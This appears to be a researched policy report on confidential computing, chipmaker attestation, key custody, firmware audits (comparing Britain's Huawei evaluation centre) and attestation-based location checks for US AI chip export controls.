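Bastian Koller, who directs the Stuttgart computing centre behind HammerHAI, said in a broadcast interview reported by Faye that operators cannot tell customers to "come back in 10 years when we have a sovereign processor". He also said, "We have to look for the data." His centre concentrates on certified data handling and designs its services so that customers can move to a large commercial cloud and back. Waiting would also mean giving up a large gain in performance. The new system is supposed to deliver twice the performance of its predecessor while drawing about 0.7 megawatts instead of 3.2, which is roughly nine times as much computing per watt.

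Koller's argument is convincing for a start-up that needs GPUs now and mainly worries about leaks or being tied to one supplier. It is less helpful to a defence ministry worried about export controls, because customers who can move freely between clouds still depend on NVIDIA if every cloud uses its chips.

Some in the industry go further and treat confidential computing as a substitute for trusting the cloud. Norbert Pohlmann, a board member of the German internet industry association eco, says companies can use it to protect data "even in uncontrolled cloud environments". Canonical argues that the technology makes data and operational sovereignty programmable, because a customer's attestation policy can specify which hardware, firmware and even geographic roots of trust to accept. But AMD, Intel and NVIDIA supply nearly all the hardware, so a policy that rejected American roots would rule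 out almost every machine a customer could rent.

### "Secure" but not "sovereign"

theCUBE Research's *The Sovereignty Litmus Test* makes the opposite case. It accepts that confidential computing solves a real security problem, but accuses vendors of selling it as national independence. Of customers who believe the marketing, it writes: "They think they have purchased autonomy. They have purchased an enclave."

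The article proposes five tests:

- which government can compel access
- who controls operations and updates
- who holds the keys
- who controls the supply of hardware and firmware
- whether a foreign party can switch the service off

It credits confidential computing alone with about one and a half of the five, and gives no credit for control of supply or for keeping the service running.

The German patient record would do well on the third test, since the HSM keeps the keys away from the operator, and on much of the second. It would do worse on supply, because Intel makes the processors and signs their firmware. Koller and theCUBE Research therefore disagree more about which risk matters most than about the technology. An enclave helps a hospital that fears a data leak a great deal, but does almost nothing for a government that fears a US supply cut.

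TheCUBE Research proposes that organisations instead run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on infrastructure they control. The article's author, who discloses that he owns a firm that builds such systems, argues that this leaves no foreign vendor for a government to compel. That is true of the cloud operator and the model's developer, but a ministry running NVIDIA GPUs on its own premises would still need NVIDIA's firmware and updates, so its system would also fail the article's supply test.

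## How much does holding the keys and running the verifier locally protect?

A buyer who has to use American chips can still choose where to keep the encryption keys and who checks the attestation report. Both choices protect much more against the cloud operator than against the chipmaker, because the buyer's keys go to any machine certified by the chipmaker's signature.

The health ministry in the earlier example could choose from six arrangements, listed from weakest to strongest. Each adds to the one above it.

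| Arrangement | Who else can still read the data | Who can still stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry supplies its own keys to the cloud | The operator, at any time | The operator |
| An external module under local law holds the keys | The operator, while the data are in use | The operator, or whoever runs the module |
| The module releases keys only after attestation | A skilled physical attacker, a chipmaker with access to the site, and often the operator through code it supplies | The same parties, plus the chipmaker and whoever runs the verifier |
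| The ministry runs the verifier | The same, but no outside verifier can approve a false machine | The operator, the module or the chipmaker |
| The ministry also stores the collateral | The same | The operator or the module at once, the chipmaker after a delay |
| The ministry has an isolated site with its own hardware | A chipmaker that can also get data out of the site | The chipmaker, slowly, by withholding updates and parts |

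Attestation reduces the number of parties who can read the data, but it adds the chipmaker to those who can stop the service. Running the verifier locally and storing the collateral mainly reduce the chipmaker's power to do so.

### Keys without attestation

A ministry that supplies its own key generates it at home and uploads it to the operator's key service. The operator then has a copy, and ANSSI warns that it can use the key whatever the chip does. The ministry can ask the operator to delete the key, which would make the stored records unreadable, but it can't check that the operator has done so.

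An external hardware security module (HSM) keeps the key in tamper-resistant hardware that the ministry or a domestic company runs. The cloud must send the module a request whenever it needs to unlock a disk, and the ministry can refuse. If an American court orders the cloud operator to hand over the stored disks, the operator can provide only encrypted data.

Once an external module has unlocked the disk, an operator can copy the records from the running server's memory. The module therefore protects the ministry's stored records and backups well, but it hardly protects a patient's records while their doctor is using the system.

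### Keys released after attestation

Confidential computing closes much of this gap if the module releases a key only after the VM has produced a valid attestation report, because an operator can then no longer get the key just by starting a server and requesting it. Germany's patient-record system works this way.

How easily someone else can interrupt the service depends on who checks the reports. In the system that Patidar and colleagues describe, the key broker sends each report to Intel's hosted verifier, which returns a signed approval. The broker checks the signature and compares the measurements itself, but it relies on Intel's service to establish that the report is authentic. If Intel refused approval or its service failed, new VMs would stay locked. Machines already running would fail their next periodic check and could be out of use in little more than an hour.

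In the same system, strict rules can stop a service without any hostile act. The broker ties each VM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. If the machine's owner gets a new address, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible and the owner has to request another VM. A ministry could not accept this rule for a VM that held its only copy of patient records.

The ministry may also not hold every key. Under NVIDIA's reference design for running proprietary models on customers' premises, the model provider controls the keys that decrypt the model. These keys, like the ministry's, go only to a machine that passes attestation. A ministry that licensed an American model on these terms could keep full control of its patient records and still lose the model at the next restart if the provider withheld the key. The June order against Anthropic makes this risk more than theoretical,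 though an open-weight model avoids it.

### Two American companies instead of one

Releasing the keys after attestation keeps the operator out only if the report covers all the code that could leak the data. *SoK* tested this condition in early 2025 on the three largest public clouds, Amazon Web Services (AWS, 31% of the market), Microsoft Azure (20%) and Google Cloud (12%). Four of the five services it examined protect whole virtual machines (VMs), and the fifth runs containers (packaged applications) inside a protected VM.

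For each service, they asked who signs the evidence, whether a customer can reproduce the measurements, and whom the customer still has to trust. They treated the cloud operator as untrusted and the chip as sound. They left out side channels, interruptions of service, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the operator also supplies the hardware.

| Service | Can the VM get its report directly from the chip? | Can the customer reproduce the firmware measurement? | Whom the customer has to trust |
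|---|---|---|---|
| Azure confidential VM | No | No | AMD and Microsoft |
| Azure confidential containers | Yes | No | AMD and Microsoft |
| AWS confidential VM | Yes | Yes | AMD and Amazon |
| Google confidential VM on AMD | Yes | No | AMD and Google |
| Google confidential VM on Intel | Yes | No | Intel and Google |

In one of the five, Microsoft's software stood between the customer and the chip's signature. On an Azure confidential VM, a Microsoft layer requests the report at launch and stores it in a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip. The customer can read the stored copy later but can't have the chip sign a fresh random number. For anything that happens after launch, the customer relies on the virtual TPM, which runs Microsoft's closed code and uses a certificate issued by Microsoft.

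Azure customers can also choose to use Microsoft's verifier, which runs in an Intel enclave. They can check the verifier's software only against a value that Microsoft supplies. A ministry that used it to check an AMD machine would therefore be relying on AMD, Microsoft and Intel.

In the other four services, the VM could get the report directly, but the customer still had to trust the operator's code. AWS did best on firmware, which it publishes, so a customer can rebuild it and get the same measurement. However, the measurement covers only the firmware. AWS also modifies the customer's operating-system image with a closed tool before launch, and the customer can't export the result to see what changed. Google's firmware was closed on both kinds of chip. On Intel machines, the report also covered the kernel and the application, but Google's firmware recorded those measurements.

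A ministry using any of the five would thus depend on two American companies, and an intelligence agency might need the help of only one. Microsoft, for example, could change the closed code that runs inside the VM's protected area. Azure's customers could see that the measurement had changed, but could not tell whether the new code was a routine update. The ministry's key module would release the key if its policy accepted Microsoft's new measurement.

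*SoK* suggests several reasons why operators keep this control. Legal duties such as those under the CLOUD Act may be one. Some customers can't supply their own firmware, and others worry mainly about the companies they share data with and regard the cloud as neutral. These are the researchers' conjectures, and the paper offers no evidence that American law shaped any of the designs.

The study goes too far in concluding that services which leave the operator trusted are, strictly speaking, superfluous. An administrator who could once read a customer's memory at will now has to get altered code into the VM, which is harder and leaves more traces. ANSSI's view that confidential VMs are usually a net benefit seems better founded. But *SoK*'s conclusion does hold for a customer who uses the technology specifically to exclude the operator. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt,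 Galanou and colleagues, 2026), the refereed version of the study, reached the same conclusion as *SoK*. Individual services may have improved since the tests, and Microsoft was already developing an open-source version of its layer at the time.

To remove the operator from the list, a customer must independently check every link from the chip to the application. Thijsman and colleagues write that this requires open formats for the evidence and, preferably, open-source firmware, boot software and verification services. The ministry could also rent whole servers and supply this software itself, if it has the engineers.

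### What a local verifier still fetches

Anyone can check an Intel report, and Intel says whoever checks it decides which checks to perform. A ministry can therefore run its own verifier, which prevents an outside service from approving a false machine or logging each launch. But vendors use the word "local" loosely. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that runs on the customer's machine and compares the GPU's evidence with reference values, but gets those values and the certificate status from NVIDIA's cloud. Intel's hosted verifier has a similar option for GPUs that replaces one call to NVIDIA's service, but Intel still relies on NVIDIA for all the collateral.

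A ministry that wants to keep verifying through an interruption must also store the collateral. AMD's chip certificates last seven years and Intel's verification collateral lasts 30 days, while NVIDIA sets no general validity period.

Each chip certificate requested from AMD is valid for seven years from the request, so a ministry that renewed its copies every January would always have at least six years left. AMD's specification doesn't state how long its revocation list stays valid.

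An operator can delay loading new Intel collateral while it installs a security fix, but Intel limits that delay to the life of the old collateral. Stored copies can also become outdated before their 30 days are up. In August 2025, Intel changed the firmware it required on several older processors. It told infrastructure providers to get new platform certificates and customers to refresh their stored copies.

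Each of NVIDIA's responses about a certificate's status has an expiry time. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the company's software keeps a stored response no longer than that, even if the customer configures a longer time.

A ministry preparing for AMD to cut it off can also request certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released. On Milan and Genoa processors, each certificate covers one combination of four version numbers. To cover the current value and the next four for each number, the ministry would need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 certificates per chip, which is tedious but feasible. The ministry should test this before relying on it, because AMD's specification also lists an error for requests above the latest version.

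A chip keeps running after any of these expiry dates passes. The ministry's own verifier checks the date, and the ministry decides what happens next. Anjuna's product rejects an AMD revocation list after 24 hours by default, long before the list expires, but an isolated customer can turn that limit off. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes a test in which a site with expired collateral must refuse to start the workload. That rule is sensible for security, but it gives NVIDIA more power to stop a site that follows the template. A hospital system and an intelligence archive could reasonably choose different rules, and each should choose before a crisis.

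### An isolated site

At an isolated site, the ministry owns the machines, employs the staff and connects nothing to the internet. No cloud operator can read the data or switch off the power. Certificates and updates are downloaded on another computer, and staff bring them in on a storage device.

The ministry still depends on the chipmaker's hardware and firmware, but a harmful update would need some way to get the records out, which is Francillon's point about the castle walls. Isolation also makes attestation less important, since the ministry no longer has to check the identity of someone else's machine. Attestation remains useful against the ministry's own administrators.

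A ministry that owns its hardware has to buy enough for its busiest day, keep spare parts and find people who can run it all. It also gives up the cloud services that made renting attractive, so few buyers will own hardware for more than their most sensitive work.

### Testing custody against the chipmaker

Most buyers will want something between a public cloud and an isolated site. Suppose the ministry rents whole AMD servers from a European operator and supplies the software itself, so that no American cloud company is involved. A national agency runs the HSM that holds the disk keys. The ministry runs its own verifier and stores AMD's collateral.

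If a VM's report passes at launch, the HSM encrypts the disk key with the public key whose hash is in the report. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it, so the operator can relay the encrypted disk key but can't read it. The four kinds of misuse described earlier affect this system very differently.

Holding the keys nationally does not protect against a false device certificate. If an agency gets AMD to certify an imitation of a protected VM, the imitation's report will pass the ministry's own verifier. The ministry's HSM, following the ministry's rules, will then encrypt the disk key for the imitation.

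The HSM's log might still help expose the attack. If the ministry launched 40 VMs and the log lists 41 key releases, the extra release would be a reason to investigate. But an attacker who replaces one of the 40 adds no entry, and the imitation can run the ministry's real software, unprotected, so doctors notice nothing.

Custody of the keys can also limit how much data a false machine exposes. The German patient-record system has a separate key for each patient, so a false machine would expose only the records of patients whose doctors used the system while that machine was in place. The ministry's simpler design uses one key for the whole disk, so a false machine would expose everything at once.

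A **harmful signed firmware update** also passes local verification if it carries the version number of a release the ministry already accepts, because the stored certificate for that version will verify the report. The AMD chip and its signature are genuine in this case, so the HSM releases the key, and the harmful firmware copies out the memory.

The ministry could insist on installing firmware itself and compare each file with other customers' copies, which would catch an update made for one site. But to do this it has to control the machine, and holding the keys doesn't give it that control.

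The ministry's preparations help against **withheld collateral**. If AMD stops supplying it, VMs that restart on the same firmware still pass, because their certificates are already in the ministry's store. The stored revocation list expires before the certificates do, and the ministry can then suspend the revocation check. This may sacrifice less protection than it seems, because AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, and revocation lists normally identify certificates by serial number. AMD's list therefore apparently can't single out one chip, and mainly serves to withdraw the intermediate keys above it.

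For the same reason, AMD probably couldn't use the list to cut off only this ministry. Revoking an intermediate key would affect every customer using that product line. NVIDIA has finer control, because each GPU has its own certificate in the chain. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that a verification result includes certificate status and any reason for revocation.

The ministry's problems would grow as it replaced hardware. A replacement processor would have no stored certificate unless the ministry had bought it as a spare and requested its certificate in advance. Security fixes would also stop arriving. On AMD machines this decline could take years, but a ministry with Intel machines would have to start accepting expired collateral within a month.

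Holding the keys and running the verifier locally defeats only one case, a **hosted verifier that reports usage**. AMD receives no message when a VM starts, so it can't count launches. It still sees certificate requests, but if the ministry makes them all when the servers arrive, AMD learns only that someone is interested in those chips, not when they run or what they do. To get a comparable result with NVIDIA GPUs, the ministry would need Trust Outpost, NVIDIA's on-site cache.

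### What a list of inspected chips adds

A false certificate would work because the verifier accepts any chip AMD vouches for. AMD's chip certificates identify individual processors, so the ministry could instead accept only chips that its own staff have inspected.

Staff would visit the data centre, check the servers for signs of tampering and have each chip sign a random number while they watched. They would list each chip's identity and public key. From then on, the HSM would release keys only to listed chips, and the verifier would reject a listed identity that came with a different public key for the same firmware. The ministry could add keys for future firmware versions from the certificates it requested in advance.

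An imitation would now fail unless AMD reproduced the private key of a chip the ministry had inspected, which it may be able to do. The list therefore makes it much harder for a thief with only AMD's signing key to pass off a false certificate, but perhaps not much harder for AMD.

The larger practical benefit of keeping a list of the ministry's own chips is protection against ordinary attackers. Researchers have extracted signing secrets from AMD's Milan processors, and a criminal could do the same with a second-hand server. The ministry's verifier would accept forged reports from that server unless it checked them against the list, and AMD's revocation list apparently couldn't exclude the server. If the verifier did check, the criminal would have to extract the secret from one of the ministry's own chips.

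The list works only where reports identify individual chips. In *SoK*'s tests, Azure and Google used chip-specific keys on AMD machines, but AWS used a key that identifies only the provider. Customers of a large public cloud would also struggle to inspect the machines, and a VM that moved to an unlisted machine would fail its next check. The method suits dedicated servers, like those in the example, much better.

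No list protects against harmful firmware, because a chip that the staff inspected and listed can still run it. They can examine the case, the seals and the circuit board, but not the microscopic circuits or the firmware's source code. To protect against such firmware, the ministry would need the chipmaker to open its designs to examination, or a signature from a second maker that the first could not supply.

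## What audit access can a government get, and what does it prove?

AMD and Intel let anyone read part of the firmware behind their confidential computing, and both have given outside security teams closer access. Those teams, from Google and Microsoft, found serious flaws, which the makers then fixed. But a government can't yet use this access to show that the chips in its own data centre match audited code and an audited design. To do that, an auditor has to close three gaps:

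- From source to binary. Auditors read source code, but a chip runs a binary, the machine code that software tools build from the source. If an auditor rebuilds the source and gets exactly the maker's file, the two match.
- From binary to installed version. The chip might run a newer file than the audited one, or a copy made for a single customer, so the auditor needs evidence of what is on the chip.
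- From design to silicon. Firmware depends on the circuits beneath it, and the factory could have made circuits that differ from the design the auditor saw.

### What the chipmakers have opened

AMD (2023) announced that it had published the source code for SEV. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, quoted in the same announcement, said more accurately that AMD had opened "portions" of its security firmware. AMD's licence lets any person or organisation copy and modify the code to evaluate it, but only for use with AMD hardware. A ministry can therefore read the published code without negotiating access.

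The licence covers firmware for one processor generation, Genoa. In May 2024 AMD's repository held the source of only one version, 1.55.25, so a ministry running another version could not tell from it what had changed. AMD also doesn't promise, in its announcement or licence, that customers can rebuild the official file. An anonymous commenter under Phoronix's *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* complained that the release lacked build scripts and other necessary files. That is weak evidence, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also lists secure-processor firmware among the layers that outsiders cannot rebuild.

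Intel has gone further with the TDX module, the software that creates and guards protected VMs on its processors. Intel's *tdx-module* repository contains the source, the signed official files, and build instructions that should produce an identical binary. Intel's loader hashes the module before running it and checks the hash against the signature. The attestation report includes this hash, so a ministry can rebuild the module, calculate the hash itself, and reject any machine that reports a different one. AMD's attestation report identifies its firmware only by version number, so a ministry can't check it this way.

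A small country could also rely on other people's rebuilds. Trask and colleagues point out that every honest rebuilder gets the same result, so just one of them can expose a substituted file by publishing a mismatch.

NVIDIA has opened less of its code. It has published the source of its Linux kernel driver since 2022, but the driver runs on the main processor, and its source doesn't show what the GPU's closed firmware does.

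Some software companies let governments read unpublished code. Microsoft, for example, runs centres where officials from participating countries can inspect the source code of products such as Windows. It is unclear whether Intel, AMD or NVIDIA offer governments similar access to chip firmware, since any such agreements could be private. Reading code in a supplier's office could help officials find flaws, but it would close none of the three gaps unless they could also build the code and compare the result with the firmware file on their own machines.

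### What outside reviewers found

The chipmakers have given their largest customers the closest known access. Forshaw (2022) describes Google's review of AMD's Secure Processor, and Google Project Zero (2023) describes its first review of Intel's TDX. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) covers a later version of TDX, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) covers Google's review of that same version.

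| Review | What the team had | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Secure Processor on Milan chips (Forshaw) | Source code and production chips for hardware attacks | 19 issues |
| TDX 1.0 (Google Project Zero) | Source code before release | 10 vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed before release |
| TDX 1.5 (Hania and colleagues) | Source code, design documents and four months with Intel's engineers | 6 vulnerabilities |
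| TDX 1.5 (Swidowski and colleagues) | Source code, Intel's guidance and a machine for live tests | 5 vulnerabilities, one of which let the operator take over a protected VM |

One of the flaws that Microsoft's team found would have defeated the health ministry's checks without any help from Intel. It involved live migration, in which an operator moves a running VM to another machine. A small helper VM on each side negotiates the encryption keys for the move. The attack had four steps:

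1. The operator starts its own malicious VM with a malicious helper.
2. The helper gives the operator the encryption key.
3. The operator exports the VM's data, decrypts them, and replaces the VM's measurements with those of the ministry's VM.
4. The operator imports the altered VM, on the same machine if it likes, and requests an attestation report.

Intel's technology would then have signed a report with false measurements, and the ministry's key broker would have released the disk key to the operator's VM. Intel fixed this by making the report always identify which helper received the VM.

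A review like this is valuable even if the buyer trusts the chipmaker completely, but it can't show that no flaws remain. Microsoft's team had already closely examined live migration and running VMs inside a protected VM. Google's team concentrated on the same two features and still found five more vulnerabilities in production code. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the project, adds that the team flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

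The reviewers also couldn't see everything. Hania and colleagues left MCHECK, a component that checks that an Intel machine's security settings are correct, out of scope, although they write that all three components they reviewed rely on it. Swidowski and colleagues couldn't review its source code because it wasn't available, and they call it "undocumented, closed source, and complex". If a company of Google's size, working with Intel's cooperation, did not get this code, a single ministry probably shouldn't expect to get it on request.

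Trask and colleagues worry less about closed firmware at this level. They argue that because it is identical for every user, a cloud operator can't alter it to target one victim. This is a good argument if the operator acts alone, but a chipmaker under government orders could sign a special version for one site.

Google and Microsoft have strong reasons to find flaws, since they sell services that run on these chips. But they are also American companies, so their reviews are less reassuring to a government worried about American legal orders. *Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023) describes Google's access to hardware, design documents and source code. Such a government would want its own reviewers to have at least that much access.

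### What remains between the code and the silicon

No form of access described so far closes the gap between design and silicon.

| Access | Source to binary | Binary to installed version | Design to silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's published SEV firmware | No promised match | Version number only | No |
| Intel's published TDX module | Yes, for the module | Yes, if the closed layers below it report honestly | No |
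| NVIDIA's published driver | The GPU's firmware stays closed | Firmware hashes, checked against NVIDIA's own values | No |
| Google's and Microsoft's reviews | Not their purpose | Not their purpose | No |

Asad and colleagues list the absence of a manufacturing backdoor among the things SEV-SNP users have to trust AMD about. A laboratory can grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design, but this destroys the chip and requires design files that the maker guards. The results also apply only to the chips examined, although rival governments could draw random samples to make cheating riskier. Common Criteria certification would bring in an independent laboratory, but ANSSI found no suitable protection profile.

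### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has tried a much more demanding audit of a foreign supplier. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where British specialists could examine the equipment it sold to the country's phone and internet companies. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how the centre worked.

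Huawei owned the centre, but the British government controlled who worked there and what they examined. All 38 staff needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they got it, usually after about six months, and one who failed had to leave. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

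The staff had access to source code and completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators that year, including default passwords and basic memory errors in code that outsiders could reach. Some serious flaws they had reported before remained in newer versions. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. It warned that a range of attackers could exploit them.

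Even with this access, the centre struggled to match source code to the binaries built from it. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the same source didn't reliably produce the same product. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of the tools gave different results each time. By early 2019 the centre had managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator had been able to install that version. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code the centre examined was the code running in British networks. The Board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk.

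The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that Huawei supplied matching source code for eight product builds in 2020, ten years after the centre opened, and fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported. The board still saw no overall improvement towards the engineering quality the NCSC expected.

As an audit should, the centre found the problems and gave operators the information to manage them. The NCSC credited it with making limited assurance possible, because Britain understood the defects in its Huawei equipment fairly well. But the centre couldn't make Huawei write better software.

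### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the core of the 5G network and cap its share of the rest at 35%. It had read years of critical audit reports by then and still considered the risk manageable. In July it ordered all Huawei equipment removed from the 5G network by 2027.

American sanctions prompted the reversal. In May the United States restricted Huawei's use of American chip technology. Britain's NCSC concluded that this increased the risk to British networks, and was concerned that it and the centre could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products. PoliticsHome reported that Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told MPs that uncertainty about Huawei's supply chain meant Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of affected equipment. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence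 think tank RUSI, also attributes the decision more to the sanctions' effect on supply than to a rethink of technical security. It also describes a severe decline in China's reputation, so politics probably played a part.

The American sanctions also disrupted the British centre that audited Huawei's equipment. Because the centre was a Huawei business unit, it was put on the American export blacklist in 2019, which reduced its output. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company, a step the board describes as the only way to keep it running.

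Public scrutiny has since declined. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the annual findings had not been published since 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government replaced the oversight board with internal arrangements.

### Could a government audit American chips the same way?

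Chip firmware should be easier to audit than Huawei's catalogue. The new features in TDX 1.5 added about 35,000 lines of code, and Google's assessment took five named authors five months of work with Intel. They also used AI models to look for flaws, and those models have improved a great deal since 2025. Intel's module is already reproducible, which Huawei needed ten years to achieve for eight product builds. A government could reasonably ask Intel to make MCHECK reproducible too, and ask AMD and NVIDIA to do the same for their security firmware.

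A government seeking audit access from an American chipmaker would have less bargaining power than Britain had with Huawei. Britain was a valuable market for Huawei, which faced strong competitors and had to overcome distrust. Buyers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives, so a single country that threatened not to buy might lose its place in the queue. The EU as a whole would have a better chance, especially if it made audit access a condition of public contracts.

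Supporters of American chips can object that Huawei is a poor comparison because most of the buyers are American allies. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2020), a law blog, the NCSC considered Huawei a high-risk supplier because Chinese law could force the company to harm Britain, China had a history of cyberattacks, Huawei's engineering was poor, and American restrictions could damage its products.

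The US, as an ally, has a better record on attacks than China, but not a clean one, since the NSA reportedly monitored the phone of the German chancellor Angela Merkel. Intel and AMD also seem to respond better to outside reviewers than Huawei did for most of the time the centre operated. American law may give Washington some power to compel a chipmaker, but how much is disputed. The supply of an ally's chips is not clearly safer, because the US government, which restricted Huawei's chips, can restrict AMD's and NVIDIA's directly.

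The objection is therefore a weak reason to skip an audit, though it does give good grounds to think deliberate sabotage less likely. The Huawei centre and the reviewers of AMD and Intel mostly found ordinary mistakes, which criminals can exploit whatever country the supplier is from. Allied governments may also find it easier to agree on access and share classified findings.

Even a thorough firmware audit would help with only one of the four misuses described earlier, harmful signed firmware. For that protection, a ministry would have to accept only audited versions, so each security fix would wait for the auditors while attackers studied the flaw it repaired. A false device certificate requires no change to the firmware. To rule one out, auditors would need to examine how the chipmaker guards and uses its signing keys, which Google's and Microsoft's published reviews did not cover.

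## How did attestation become tied to US export controls?

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get large numbers of them into the country. Many members of Congress now want exporters to verify where their chips are after a sale. The cheapest reliable method uses attestation, so the signature that a foreign health ministry checks before trusting a rented server could also help the US government check on the server's owner.

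### Smuggled chips and overstretched inspectors

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, warns that such estimates are very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows what share of the smuggling they account for.

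The Financial Times found that NVIDIA chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months through Southeast Asian ports, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four federal cases in which chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars were moved using shell companies and false paperwork. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces other likely routes, including purchases by universities.

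Megaspeed, a Singapore company, spent at least $4.6 billion on NVIDIA servers. This is the largest figure in the debate, and it measures purchases rather than smuggling. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US officials are investigating whether it also smuggled chips into China. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was smuggling chips there (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

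In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, Fortune reported. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

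The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls using trade data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to buyers abroad. Feldgoise gives two reasons why these methods miss so much. Factories outside the United States make most of the exported chips, so American officers have few chances to intervene. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it. Often a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

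American agents have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes. These devices can expose one shipment at a time. Inspectors can visit only a small share of the world's data centres, and owners can prepare for announced visits.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

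A location check can start from a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place. For example, an exporter might declare that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, where there is also a landmark server.

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a key that traces back to the chipmaker, as in ordinary attestation, and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then verifies the signature.

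Because the number is new each time, an accomplice near the landmark can't prepare the answer in advance. The signature identifies the chip, and the clock limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Southern China is nearly twice that far away, so the chip can't be there. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

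The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Nobody can make it look nearer by sending the signal faster than the cable allows. The chip is usually well inside the limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. The chip also needs time to sign, and each millisecond of signing time that the landmark counts as travel time adds 100 km to the limit.

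A cautious regulator would allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre. They carry signals at close to the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the distance limit for a 10-millisecond round trip to 1,500 km. A test from Kuala Lumpur could still rule out a chip being in China. This would be much harder from Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. Even at fibre speed, the reply would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds.

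CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighbouring data centres. GPS is more precise outdoors, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

### Ways around the check

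The method depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key, as researchers have done with AMD's Milan processors, could put it on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur that would answer promptly while the chip ran in China. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. BIS and a foreign ministry that uses attestation to protect its data would therefore both depend on the key staying secret.

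A smuggler can more easily keep the chip offline, so that the landmark gets no reply. The missing reply is useful to BIS only if it knows that the chip should have answered. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore suggests combining timed checks with a central register of chips. Inspectors could start with the owners whose chips had stopped replying, though some of those chips would be broken or in storage.

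The check can't show who is using a chip. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. This gap is serious because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without moving them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

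Still, timed checks did better than the alternatives when Feldgoise and his colleagues compared them with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip. They judged only timed checks and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. They recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

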